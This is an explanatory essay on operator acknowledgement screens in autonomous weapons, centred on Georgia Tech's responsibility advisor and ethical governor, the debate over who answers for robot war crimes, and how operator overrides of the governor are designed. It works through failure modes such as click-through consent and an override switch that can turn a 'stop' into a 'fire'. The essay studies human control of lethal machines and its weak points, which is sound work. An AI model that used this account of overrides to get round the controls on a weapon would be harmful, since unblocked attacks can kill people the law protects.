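# Operator acknowledgement of obligations and prohibitions in autonomous weapons and robots

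## What an acknowledgement step is meant to do

In an acknowledgement step, an interface requires the operator to confirm that they have received a rule and accept it, for example by ticking a box, typing a name or repeating an instruction. Makers of civilian drones and cars use these steps on a large scale, and researchers have designed them for weapons that choose their own targets. Before such a weapon begins to act, the operator reads what it must and must not do, confirms that they understand, and takes responsibility for the result.

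*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype from the Georgia Institute of Technology and a test mission in which enemy fighters have gathered in a cemetery. The operator logs in, picks the mission and reads a plain-text description of an obligation to fire on enemy targets. Clicking "next" counts as a statement that the operator knows the rule. A later screen sets out a prohibition on firing at targets near cultural property, and the operator clicks again. At the end, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the software passes the rules to the part of the robot's control system that will enforce them. The test took place in a simulator and involved no soldiers; one of the experimenters played a naive user.

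### Weapons, operators and rules

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A common starting point is the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under its definition, as explained in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses almost the same definition. The US definition may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

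The law of armed conflict and rules of engagement both bind the operator, the person who activates the weapon, supervises it or can stop it. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how war is fought. Kiernan, in *Human Factors Considerations in Autonomous Lethal Unmanned Aerial Systems*, identifies two of its principles: discrimination, which means directing force only at the threat and never at non-combatants, and proportionality, which Kiernan defines as force at a level that fits the threat. (Lawyers usually use proportionality more narrowly, to mean that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.) Rules of engagement are a military authority's orders on when, where and against whom soldiers may use force in a particular operation. They change from one operation to the next, while the law mostly stays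 the same. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that American operators of autonomous weapons must follow both, along with treaties and weapon safety rules.

A prohibition is a rule that forbids an action whatever the mission demands. An obligation ordinarily means any duty on the operator, but in the Georgia Tech design it is a rule that requires, and so authorises, the machine to use force in stated conditions. This is stricter than a permission to fire, which would let the machine shoot at anything the law did not forbid. Under the Georgia Tech design, the machine can shoot only when the mission's rules of engagement require it and no prohibition applies. In the cemetery, both the obligation to fire and the prohibition apply, so the robot has to hold its fire. Arkin and colleagues also think this helps with assigning blame, because every shot is based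 on a written rule that somebody accepted.

### From a legal rule to a line on a screen

People rewrite the prohibition about cultural property several times before the operator reads it. It begins as a law that forbids armed forces to attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion. A military authority combines the law with its own aims in a written order, for instance to engage groups of enemy fighters inside a certain area and leave protected sites alone. A programmer turns the order into a constraint, a condition that a computer can evaluate. The Georgia Tech constraint for this case has two parts, roughly "the machine has identified the target" and "the target is near a cultural landmark", and the software blocks the shot when both are true. Finally, somebody describes the constraint in plain English for the operator.

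Something can go wrong at each stage. In Arkin and colleagues' account of the law, the fighters are safe because they stand *within* a cultural property, but the prohibition that the user reads covers targets *near* one, which is a larger area. Applying it also requires a distance in metres and a map that shows the cemetery, and a short description can easily omit both. Kiernan raises a broader problem with rule-based machines, that no set of rules can anticipate every situation, and on the battlefield soldiers fill the gaps with judgement.

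The operator accepts a rule written in English, but the machine executes a programmer's translation of it. If the programmer has set "near" at 50 metres and the operator pictures 500, the operator has accepted in good faith a rule that the machine will not follow, and even a careful reading of the screen would not reveal this. Arkin and colleagues recognise at least part of the problem. They hold responsible both the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into machine-readable form, and they recall that badly worded or badly conveyed rules have contributed to needless deaths of soldiers and to violations of the law even without robots. A more recent proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), would have machines execute rules of engagement directly as clauses, with a legal officer to review them. That review should catch some bad translations, but it would not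 by itself tell the operator that "near" means 50 metres.

The Georgia Tech prototype shows the operator every obligation for the mission, but only those prohibitions that are new or have changed since the operator's last training. The designers rely on classroom training for the other prohibitions.

### Four purposes, one tick

Informing the operator is the most obvious purpose of the step, and probably the hardest to achieve. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, sets out the standard account of situational awareness: a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean, and projects what will happen next. An operator who has absorbed the cemetery rule, for example, can predict that the robot will not fire once the fighters walk in through the gate. Ticking a box is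 weak evidence that the operator has perceived the rule, and hardly any evidence that they understand it or can predict its effects.

A designer may also want the step to prompt a decision. The operator then needs an alternative to accepting, such as refusing, choosing another mission or calling a superior, and new information that could affect the choice. The step does little to prompt a decision if the screen has only an "accept" button and the operator's commander expects a launch in five minutes.

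Authorising is another, much simpler purpose. The robot stays where it is until somebody with the right authority ticks the box. The mechanism works the same whatever that person knows, but who they are matters a good deal, so the Georgia Tech software checks the operator's identity and training date before it displays any rules.

An acknowledgement step also provides evidence for later. After a possible war crime, investigators need a record that leads to a person, and Arkin and colleagues want designers to build that record-keeping into the machine. Boulanin and colleagues go further and treat the ability to trace a weapon's effects back to people as a condition of using it lawfully. A typed name with the time beside it is good evidence for tracing responsibility.

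The purposes of an acknowledgement step call for different designs. Someone who mainly wants evidence for a later investigation will want the screen to show every rule in full, whereas an operator who needs to learn what has changed since yesterday is better served by two lines. A single screen designed for both tends to work better as evidence, because software can almost certainly record a click but has no comparably reliable way to record whether the operator considered the rules.

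Suppose an operator has launched the same robot on the same patrol every night for three weeks. Tonight the rules of engagement have changed, and a new obligation requires the robot to engage any truck carrying more than six people after dark. The operator knows from watching the road that farm workers ride home along it in open trucks. The new rule is on the seventh of nine screens. The operator clicks through all nine in twelve seconds, as usual, and types a name. The log records the operator's identity, the time, the exact text of each rule and nine separate acceptances. The evidence is complete and the authorisation is valid, but the one person who could have told a superior that the rule was a terrible mistake never found out about it. This is formal compliance, in which somebody completes a required step without the understanding or judgement that the step is meant to secure. The Georgia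 Tech prototype is open to this problem because its design requires the operator to understand the justification for each obligation, but the prototype registers only a click.

### Before the mission, at each target, or during the flight

People who say a human is "in control" of a weapon may be referring to different moments. An acknowledgement before the mission covers a class of events that have not happened yet. Approval of a target concerns one specific object, such as a particular truck, at the time of the decision. Under supervision, the machine selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can step in.

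The Pentagon and academics use different terms for the operator's role. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator must select the targets, or a specific group of them, while academics say it has a human "in the loop". If the operator only supervises, the Pentagon calls the weapon "operator-supervised" and academics say it has a human "on the loop". Arkin and colleagues take some older terms from the military writer Klein. In "command by negation", a human overseer monitors the machine's engagements and can override its decision to fire or to hold fire. With a "clear to fire", people have located and identified the target before the vehicle arrives. A "kill box" is an area in which the machine may release its weapons once it has identified a target and obtained release authority. Confirming a kill box before launch is closest to acknowledging a rule. The hardware alone does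 not determine which term applies. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

The timing matters because it determines what the person can know. Boulanin and colleagues explain that the surroundings partly trigger an autonomous weapon, so its users can decide to use force much further in advance than with older weapons, based on assumptions about conditions at the time of the attack. The users may not know the exact target, place or moment. In a scenario published in Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered to find cover. The commander approved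 an attack on a formation, so it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. If the swarm then breaks the law of armed conflict, it is also unclear how far the commander's approval extends.

McFarland argues in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* that the duties in the law of armed conflict rest on people, who can meet them only if they have enough information about the attack and the weapon's behaviour, and enough power to affect that behaviour as circumstances change. Before launch, an operator has plenty of power over the robot but must rely largely on forecasts. During the mission, the information improves but the operator's power becomes less reliable. Puscas reports that supervisors cannot keep up their attention constantly, and that the more reliable a machine is, the less likely its overseer is to be ready when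 it fails. Operators should therefore both acknowledge their duties carefully before launch and supervise the mission, because neither step makes up for neglecting the other.

### Five questions

Acknowledgement steps vary a lot between a missile battery and a family car, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

1. What did the operator see? It might be the full rule, a summary or only the changes, and the text might or might not match what the machine would actually do.
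2. What did the operator have to do? Clicking once through a page of rules is less work than ticking each rule separately or typing a name. More work does not guarantee more thought, though it makes it a little harder to finish by reflex.
3. Did anyone test whether the operator understood? In a read-back, the receiver repeats an instruction aloud and the sender confirms or corrects it, which catches mishearing. Asking "will the robot fire if they go into the cemetery?" would catch misunderstanding as well.
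4. Could the step change the decision? This depends on whether the operator could refuse, had the time to, and would have learned any reason to.
5. Who answered for the outcome? The person whose name is in the log may not be the one who faced an inquiry, a court or a damages claim, and sometimes nobody did.

Habituation, the decline in attention to a message that a person sees repeatedly, such as a cookie notice, affects most of these purposes. A step that made the operator of the invented patrol stop and read on the first night may have no effect by the twentieth, so a single trial with new users will probably overstate how well it works.

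Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In Puscas's account of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a badly designed display contributed to the airliner being identified as a fighter jet, and overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system kept the crew from challenging that identification. An operator with the same confidence has little reason to refuse a mission that the software has already presented as ready.

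A responsibility gap opens when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible, for example because nobody could have predicted or controlled what it did. Arkin and colleagues hope that explicit acceptance by a named operator can help close it. A name in a log gives investigators someone to hold responsible, but whether that is fair depends on what the person knew and could have prevented, and signing does not give them more knowledge or control.

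## The Georgia Tech responsibility advisor

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan built the responsibility advisor in 2009 to answer the philosophical argument that nobody can fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. They thought somebody could be, provided that people knowingly accepted responsibility before the mission. Once the operator has accepted the rules, the advisor sends them to the ethical governor, a program that checks every shot the robot proposes during the mission.

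### The dispute over responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon takes part in an atrocity that would normally count as a war crime. He relies on a condition from just war theory that armies may kill only if somebody can justly answer for killings that turn out to be wrong. Sparrow thinks that neither the engineers who designed the weapon, nor the commander who sent it out, nor the machine itself can meet this condition. Punishing the machine would be pointless, he argues, because it cannot suffer. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, quotes the central step in Sparrow's case for ruling out the engineers and the commander, which is that if an agent acts for its own ends, nobody else can answer for what it does. Sparrow has in mind future weapons with something like beliefs and values, which will sometimes surprise everyone. Simpson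 and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call this argument the responsibility trilemma and treat it as the most important one against killer robots, which they defend.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, is more concerned with control. To be responsible for an action, a person has to know the relevant facts, be free to decide, and have suitable alternatives. Operators of ordinary machines meet these conditions because they can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and by switching it on they signal that they accept responsibility for it. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that. If a machine keeps learning while it works, nobody can write a manual that says what it will do. Matthias imagines an office elevator that adjusts itself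 to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this and cannot justly be blamed.

Matthias agrees that people can accept responsibility for a machine if they have enough control over it. The advisor is meant to give operators the equivalent of the missing manual for each mission.

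Arkin and colleagues reply that armies already use weapons that apply force with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships, and hardly anyone complains that there is nobody to blame for them. (People do object to anti-personnel landmines, but because they explode no matter who steps on them.) They add that Sparrow overlooks the possibility of building the laws of war into the robot. Against Matthias, they point out that the parts of their design that enforce the rules contain no neural networks or similar methods, so people can always read and correct the rules. In the same introduction, they call the responsibility problem solvable but say it would be naïve to expect the advisor to solve all of it, since even international courts find it hard to assign responsibility for human war crimes.

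A hypothetical case shows how far the reply works. An operator accepts an obligation to fire on groups of armed men in a valley, types their name and launches a drone, which kills six farmers carrying long-handled tools. If the rule required the drone to treat anyone with a long object as armed, and the operator read this on the screen and accepted it, blaming both the operator and whoever wrote the rule seems fair. But if the rule was fine and the recognition software mistook hoes for rifles in low sun, which it had never done in testing, signing gave the operator no knowledge of the fault and no power to prevent it.

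People sometimes take on responsibility for things outside their control, as when a dog owner promises to pay for whatever the dog breaks. Such a promise works well for compensation but badly for guilt, since no decent court would jail the owner for an unforeseeable injury just because of the promise. Sparrow is writing about war crimes, where guilt is what matters.

Schieman rejects Sparrow's argument for a different reason. If acting autonomously means acting purely for one's own ends, no soldier has ever done it, because soldiers fight for a political community and under commanders, with whom they share responsibility. Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and younger sister. In an earlier mental health screening, Green had said four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis.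 Schieman holds Green guilty, but also blames the leaders who kept him on duty when they had every reason to doubt that he could kill discriminately. A commander who sends out a robot despite similar evidence would be at fault in the same way.

If Schieman is right, there is no responsibility gap, but the advisor is not the main reason. The leaders' guilt depends on their position and on what they knew or should have known, and a signature would not have changed it. A signature mainly affects proof, because an operator who has clicked through a rule will find it harder to claim ignorance. In principle, Arkin and colleagues want the people who write and translate the rules to accept responsibility as well, but the prototype takes a typed name only from the operator, and its designers assume that a commander has approved the missions on offer. The danger is that, after a wrongful killing, investigators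 would find only one name in the advisor's record, quite possibly that of the most junior person involved.

Arkin later attacked Sparrow's premise more directly. In a chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), he distinguishes a philosopher's idea of autonomy, which involves free will, from a roboticist's, which is only the delegation of decisions to a machine that a human has programmed in advance. By the roboticist's definition, the robot has no ends of its own, so Sparrow's central step does not apply to it. *What's so bad about killer robots?* (2016) takes a similar view, that these robots carry out targeting decisions their programmers have made, but objects to them anyway because they replace human agency in war. Arkin's definition does not solve Matthias's problem, because a machine without free will can still be impossible to predict.

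### The five steps

The advisor is part of MissionLab, Georgia Tech's software for planning robot missions. Users cannot launch a mission until they have completed the advisor's steps.

The advisor first checks the user's identity. The user enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and the software sends these to a stand-in for the Global Information Grid, the Pentagon's information network, for verification. Arkin and colleagues want this check partly because, in their account, only military personnel have the legal authority to conduct lethal operations. The training date also determines which rules appear later.

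Next the user picks a mission from a library that an authorised commander has filled. They can compare missions, read a summary and history of each, and rehearse one in simulation. The user has the most choice at this step, although the commander has supplied every option.

The software then retrieves the obligations for the chosen mission and displays them one at a time. After reading the plain-text description, the user clicks to confirm that they are aware of and familiar with the obligation. The next screen shows related news cases that illustrate the ethical side of the obligation, each with a detailed description, a summary, the applicable laws of war and a relevance rating. This order is odd because the cases are meant to help the user understand the obligation, but a user who learns from them that similar obligations have led to disaster has already acknowledged this one.

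Prohibitions come fourth and work the same way, except that the user sees only those that are new or have changed since their training. Finally, the software tells the user they are authorised to conduct the mission, and the user types their name to accept responsibility for how it goes.

The software has no questions that an operator could answer incorrectly, and each step describes only what happens when the operator accepts. An operator who thought an obligation was unlawful could presumably stop, but the prototype has no screen for recording the objection or sending it to a superior.

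### Which rules the operator sees

The split between obligations and prohibitions matches how the robot stores them. Obligations come from the rules of engagement for one mission and go into what the designers call short-term memory. Prohibitions encode the laws of war, which apply to every mission, and stay in long-term memory.

Showing every obligation makes sense because training cannot cover a rule that a commander wrote yesterday, and because in this design only an obligation can justify a shot. An operator who misses one has authorised killings without knowing on what grounds. But if the operator forgets a prohibition, the governor still enforces it. Leaving out the familiar prohibitions also shortens the procedure, which probably makes the operator more likely to read the rest.

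But the design assumes that operators will remember their training and be able to use it. The date of a course shows which rules it could have covered, but not what the operator remembers. If the rules had not changed in three years, an operator who trained three years ago would see no prohibitions, just like one who trained last week.

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* later cited a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. They reported that they had received ethics training, yet 28% of the soldiers and 31% of the marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. The survey covered troops on the ground, not drone operators, and they may not have known how to respond for reasons other than forgetting a rule. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that past training can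 replace a reminder before the mission.

An operator who has forgotten a prohibition cannot predict when the robot will refuse to fire. They may mistake a correct refusal for a malfunction, and the design lets people reverse the governor's decision.

### What the designers planned and what they built

Arkin and colleagues describe the advisor as partially implemented, and the missing parts matter.

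| The design | The prototype |
|---|---|
| The operator confirms that training has taught them all the prohibitions, and accepts later changes in writing | The user enters a training date and clicks through new or changed prohibitions |
| Each obligation comes with a justification at several levels of detail, and the operator can dig as deep as they need | Each obligation has a plain-text description, and a screen of related news cases follows it |
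| Explanations cover why force is militarily necessary, how the robot identifies a target and how it keeps force proportionate | Arkin and colleagues do not report explanations of this kind |
| Expert ethicists judge past missions, and the operator confirms having read and considered their opinions | News cases carry a relevance rating, but apparently no ethicist's verdict |
| The operator gives a final authorisation | The user types a name |

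The prototype's process for getting and recording consent is fairly complete, but its explanations are much less so. The operator reads a plain-text line saying that enemy convoys are targets, but isn't told how the robot decides that some trucks are an enemy convoy. The operator would need to know this to foresee a mistake.

The plan's most unusual feature is its use of ethicists, whose judgements Arkin and colleagues compare to a second or third opinion. The planned library would have covered missions by both people and machines. These judgements might have given an operator a respectable reason to turn down a mission their commander had already approved. But operators might also have treated a favourable verdict on an old mission as permission for a new one that differed in some important way.

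### How the governor uses the rules

The ethical governor takes its name from the mechanical governor that kept steam engines within safe limits. When the robot's control software proposes to fire, the governor first turns the information from the sensors and the mission file into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". It then goes through the prohibitions. If the conditions of even one of them hold, the robot may not shoot. If none do, the governor looks for an obligation whose conditions hold, and without one the robot may not shoot either. Writing F for each prohibition and O for each obligation, and counting a rule as true when its conditions hold, the test is:

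may fire = not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ)

A proposed shot that passes still has to be proportionate. The governor searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. It compares that harm with a table that grades targets from one to five by importance and allows more damage for more important ones. If no combination is acceptable, the robot does not fire.

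In one simulated run, a drone found an enemy convoy close to a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. An obligation required it to engage enemy convoys, and no prohibition ruled out the attack as a whole. The governor rejected a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged the hospital, and found another that spared both buildings. People in the taxi might still have died, and the damage table allowed this. Georgia Tech invented the figures for the demonstration. The operator's screens show obligations and prohibitions, but nothing indicates that they also show the damage table. An operator could therefore accept the rule about convoys without knowing that it also meant accepting possible deaths like those in the taxi.

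### The cemetery and the Apache

The cemetery scenario re-enacts an event that the Associated Press reported in September 2006, when the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor never weighs the obligation to fire on enemy targets against the prohibition on firing near cultural property, though the two may seem to an operator to conflict. In the governor's simulated version of the scenario, a drone identifies a group of enemy fighters inside a kill zone that contains a cemetery, and its control software proposes an attack. The governor records these facts, including that the target is near a cultural landmark. It checks the prohibitions first, finds that the one on cultural landmarks applies, and blocks the shot. It would do the same if a commander added ten more obligations to attack the group. The drone then returns to its mission, and the governor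 reports which rule blocked the attack.

The prohibition on attacking cultural property comes from the laws of war, so the advisor would normally not show it and would rely on the operator's training instead. The user in the test of the advisor did see it, which implies that the software treated it as new or changed for that user. An operator with up-to-date training would see the obligation to fire but no prohibition, unless some other restriction was new. The robot would still hold its fire at the cemetery, but the operator would have to remember the prohibition to expect that.

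The other scenario comes from a video called "Apache Rules the Night". The crew of an Apache helicopter fires on three insurgents planting a roadside bomb, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot is then ordered to kill the wounded man. Arkin and colleagues think this probably violated the rules that protect people who have surrendered or are out of the fight. They report that, for a similar mission flown by a drone, the advisor notified its user of the relevant duties towards prisoners of war. (They call these duties "obligations", although an obligation in their design is normally a rule that requires force.) The problem in the video arose from an order given during the mission. A reminder before take-off might have helped the pilot to refuse, but the governor's procedure is more relevant, since it reclassifies a wounded target as a non-combatant and requests that friendly forces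 take him prisoner.

### The feasibility test

Arkin and colleagues tested whether the advisor informed users of all the obligations and prohibitions of a mission. The experimenter, acting as a naïve user, logged on and tried to carry out a mission in each of the two scenarios. They report success in both, meaning the software displayed the rules it should have.

This is a check that the software works. The report includes no questions about the rules, no reading times and no comparison with a different interface. An experimenter already knows the rules, so even a perfect score on a comprehension quiz would have meant little. The results don't show whether a real operator would understand the obligations or turn down a mission because of them.

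Arkin and colleagues recognised that this was missing and wrote that experiments were under way on how the advisor affects people's decisions. These would try to determine whether advised users follow the laws of war and rules of engagement better than unadvised users, which would have been a proper test of the idea. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, which Arkin drew mainly from his 2009 book on governing lethal robots, does not report this comparison and still lists a way to make responsibility clear and explicit among the "daunting problems remaining". His UNODA chapter does not report it either. If anyone completed the experiments, the results do not seem to have been published.

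The governor outlasted the advisor. By 2017 Arkin was describing a version for health care, in which a small humanoid robot steps in when relations between a patient with early-stage Parkinson's disease and their caregiver start to go wrong. He described the original governor as a prototype, and thought ethical software of this kind was probably a decade or two away from the battlefield. The advisor never got beyond simulation, so no operator has had to answer for an outcome after clicking through it.

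### Machines that learn

The advisor depends on rules that people can read. Matthias explains that a symbolic system stores its knowledge as explicit statements, which anyone with access can inspect and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights. People can test how the network behaves, but they cannot read what it has learned or find out what it has failed to learn. If a weapon worked entirely this way, its advisor would have no list of obligations to display.

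Arkin and colleagues dealt with this by keeping such methods out of the ethical parts of the robot. They made one exception for the ethical adaptor, a component that can change the rules based on experience. It can change only the explicit rules, never during a mission, and the operator must be told of each change before the next launch. With these restrictions, their reply to Matthias is good as far as the rules are concerned.

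An operator can easily read the rule "Do not fire on targets near a cultural landmark", but the governor can apply it only after the robot has decided that the shape on its camera is a group of fighters and that the field behind them is a cemetery. Weapons designers today would very likely use neural networks for this recognition. The governor's design requires the robot to reach a set level of certainty before it treats something as a target, and its creators call accurate recognition in the confusion of battle a major assumption. The difficulty is also partly legal, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants, which is hard to turn into instructions for a camera. An operator could therefore read and accept every rule without knowing how often the robot mistakes a funeral for a military gathering.

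An advisor for such a system could show measured error rates instead, for example that the robot wrongly labelled 3 in 100 civilian groups in testing. Matthias doubts that this would help, because a statistic can't rule out a particular error and so doesn't settle who is responsible. That seems too strong. An operator who knows the error rate and launches over a crowded market has knowingly risked other people's lives, and can fairly be held responsible for that. But the rate has to hold in the conditions of the mission, and the displayed rate may no longer be accurate if the system keeps learning after the tests.

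### Critics of the governor

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, criticised the Georgia Tech work and called the idea of an ethical governor dangerously misleading. One of his objections is that the military has a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine has no reason to defeat its governor, because a runaway engine harms the owner too. But a military that builds a governor into a weapon also wants to win, and sooner or later the governor will block an attack it wants to make. Matthias concludes that this conflict makes effective control impossible. That is probably an overstatement, since armies do sometimes follow legal advice that means giving up a target. But the criticism fits the advisor well, because the organisation that wants the mission flown also writes the rules, fills the library and employs the person who clicks "next". The ethicists' opinions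 might have added an outside view, but the prototype did not include them.

Matthias also objects that the governor treats morality as correcting deviations from a standard, which leaves out conscience and dissent. Arkin and colleagues do give an "unequivocal yes" to the question of whether an autonomous weapon may refuse an unethical order. But their prototype gives the operator, the only one in the arrangement with a conscience, much less room to dissent.

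Matthias also argues that the design conflates laws, rules of engagement and moral rules, which have different properties. Arkin answers in the UNODA chapter that war is an easier case than most because just war theory provides an agreed basis for behaviour on the battlefield. He told Robohub in an interview that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". But he also acknowledges in the chapter that ethical rules are usually abstract, that their terms are open to interpretation, and that they often conflict in particular situations. Each description fits some rules. A ban on bombing hospitals is fairly explicit, but a rule against excessive harm to civilians requires a judgement each time, and the governor replaces that judgement with a table somebody filled in beforehand. Matthias worries about this kind of substitution, in which experimental software settles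 ethical questions about war out of public view.

Neither philosopher softened his position much. In a German magazine interview, *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch* (Reisener and Lehr, 2012), Matthias said that the use of autonomous war robots would be defensible only in an alternative universe. Sparrow returned to the dispute in *Robots and respect*, criticising the idea that "ethical robots" or human oversight would make up for a machine's limited ability to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones.

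Arkin's most general defence compares robots with human soldiers. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* claims that robots can behave better than people, not that they will behave perfectly. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure, and it does not get angry when a friend dies. In the Surgeon General's survey, which Arkin cites, about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants, and fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. Arkin concludes from this and other evidence that it is unrealistic to expect normal human beings to obey the laws of war in battle, even with training.

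This argument gives some support to the governor, provided the recognition problem can be solved. It fits poorly with the advisor, which relies on a person from the same armed forces to remember the prohibitions, understand the obligations and refuse a bad mission. An operator at a planning desk is calmer than a soldier under fire and may well do better. The experiment comparing advised and unadvised users could have shown whether operators do.

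## Overriding a prohibition in the Georgia Tech design

When the ethical governor blocks an attack, as it did at the cemetery, people can still make the robot fire. They can also stop an attack that the governor has allowed. Arkin and colleagues call both actions overrides. They worked out how overrides should operate, but the prototype they report covers only the steps before the mission.

### The permission-to-fire variable

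The robot can use its weapons only while a true-or-false value, the permission-to-fire variable, is true. The governor normally controls it. The operator's override is a second true-or-false value, and the design combines the two with exclusive OR (XOR), a logical function that gives "true" when exactly one of its inputs is true:

final permission = governor's setting XOR operator's override

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Final permission | Result |
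|---|---|---|---|
| False (do not fire) | False (no override) | False | The robot holds its fire |
| False (do not fire) | True (override) | True | The robot can fire despite the governor |
| True (may fire) | False (no override) | True | The robot fires, as its obligation requires |
| True (may fire) | True (override) | False | The operator has stopped the attack |

An override therefore has no fixed meaning of its own. It reverses whatever the governor has decided.

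### Stopping and releasing the weapon

One person can stop the weapon with one action at the console, which Arkin and colleagues compare to an emergency stop. They also want the screen to show the operator which obligations the robot will then neglect, but the operator does not have to read any explanation before stopping it.

Releasing the weapon is much harder. If the operator still wants to attack the fighters in the cemetery, the screen lists each prohibition the attack appears to violate, with the reasoning and any relevant expert opinion on earlier cases. The operator can ask for more detail, down to a restatement of the law. They must then acknowledge that they understand each violation and tick it off separately.

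Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must also authorise the release with codes. Arkin and colleagues adapted this requirement from an existing safety rule for unmanned systems. Each person must send a separate message, in the right order, and neither message may originate on the platform that launched the robot. The software logs the override and immediately notifies higher authorities, military lawyers and "International Authorities". Arkin and colleagues expect the prospect of this notification to make operators think harder. It may well, but the notice goes out only after the override has been accepted, too late for a lawyer to prevent the attack.

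The difference between the two procedures makes sense because a mistaken release can kill people whom the law protects, while a mistaken stop usually means that the military loses a target. A mistaken stop can also lead to the deaths of soldiers whom the robot was defending.

The release procedure is a better acknowledgement step than the one before the mission. The operator reads the prohibition when it applies to a particular target, and can refuse by doing nothing. They also see long-standing prohibitions that the responsibility advisor would have left to their training. But the software still accepts a tick as proof that the operator understands.

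The procedure also has a gap when the governor blocks a shot only because no obligation requires it. The operator then has no violated prohibition to read or tick, though two people would still have to authorise the attack.

Once people have released the weapon, Arkin and colleagues no longer regard the robot as autonomous. They see it as an extension of the soldier, and the operator or operators must accept all responsibility for what they do with it. This is fairer than holding an operator responsible for a recognition error that nobody could foresee, because operators who release the weapon have seen the target and the rule and chosen to go ahead.

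### The second trigger pull

The governor continues to check the rules after an override. If the operator is about to violate one by firing, Arkin and colleagues recommend a "two-trigger" pull. The first pull produces a short warning about the apparent violation, and the operator must pull again to fire, which also confirms that they accept responsibility. If no obligation requires the shot, the warning can include that too, which partly fills the gap in the release procedure.

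The second pull is useful because conditions may have changed since the two people gave their authorisation. They might have approved an attack on fighters in an empty cemetery a minute before a funeral procession arrived. A new warning about civilians would give the operator a reason to stop.

However, an operator who has just spent several minutes obtaining permission will expect a warning, and may pull again without reading it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which similarly argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little if any judgement. The second pull would work better if the warning showed only what had changed since the authorisation, particularly as people tire of repeated alerts.

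### When "stop" could mean "fire"

Using exclusive OR creates a hazard that Arkin and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the console has a single override switch that works as in the table. The governor has permitted an attack on a convoy when the operator notices an ambulance pulling up beside it and reaches for the switch. Half a second before the operator presses the switch, the governor also detects the ambulance and changes its setting to false. Pressing the switch now reverses a refusal and permits the weapon to fire. This failure is most likely when the operator and the governor detect the same danger at about the same time.

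If the override stays on, it can permit an attack well after the operator used it to stop one. For example, an operator might stop an attack at noon and leave the override on. Ten minutes later, the drone finds another target beside a hospital, and the governor withholds permission. The override then allows the drone to fire.

The two-person rule would prevent the first accident if the software checked the governor's setting when the operator pressed the switch. The software would treat the press as a request to release the weapon and keep the weapon blocked until two people had authorised the release. To prevent the second accident, the software would have to repeat this check whenever the governor's setting changed.

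Separate controls are a simpler remedy. Arkin described something like this to Communications of the ACM: a negative override like a "big red button" for stopping the robot, and a positive one for when the robot refuses to engage and the operator insists. If R means that two people have authorised a release, and S means that somebody has pressed stop, the rule becomes:

may fire = (governor permits or R) and not S

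Pressing stop now blocks the weapon regardless of what the governor does before or after. The release should also apply to only one target and expire quickly. Otherwise, R would still be true when the drone found its next target.

### Does a second person add judgement?

The two-person rule is best known from nuclear weapons. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* says the rule is meant to prevent a lone individual from carrying out an incorrect or unauthorised act, and describes missile silos with two keys too far apart for one person to turn both in time. This arrangement is a barrier to a lone launch even if the second person has no opinion about the launch. US Air Force rules also require members of a two-person team to know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly.

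The Georgia Tech override would be a good barrier against a lone operator who was malicious or careless, but it is less clear that it would add judgement to the decision to attack. The design requires two independent messages, which could both rest on one person's opinion. It shows the violated prohibitions to the operator, but its description does not include showing them to the superior, who could authorise the attack on the operator's word alone.

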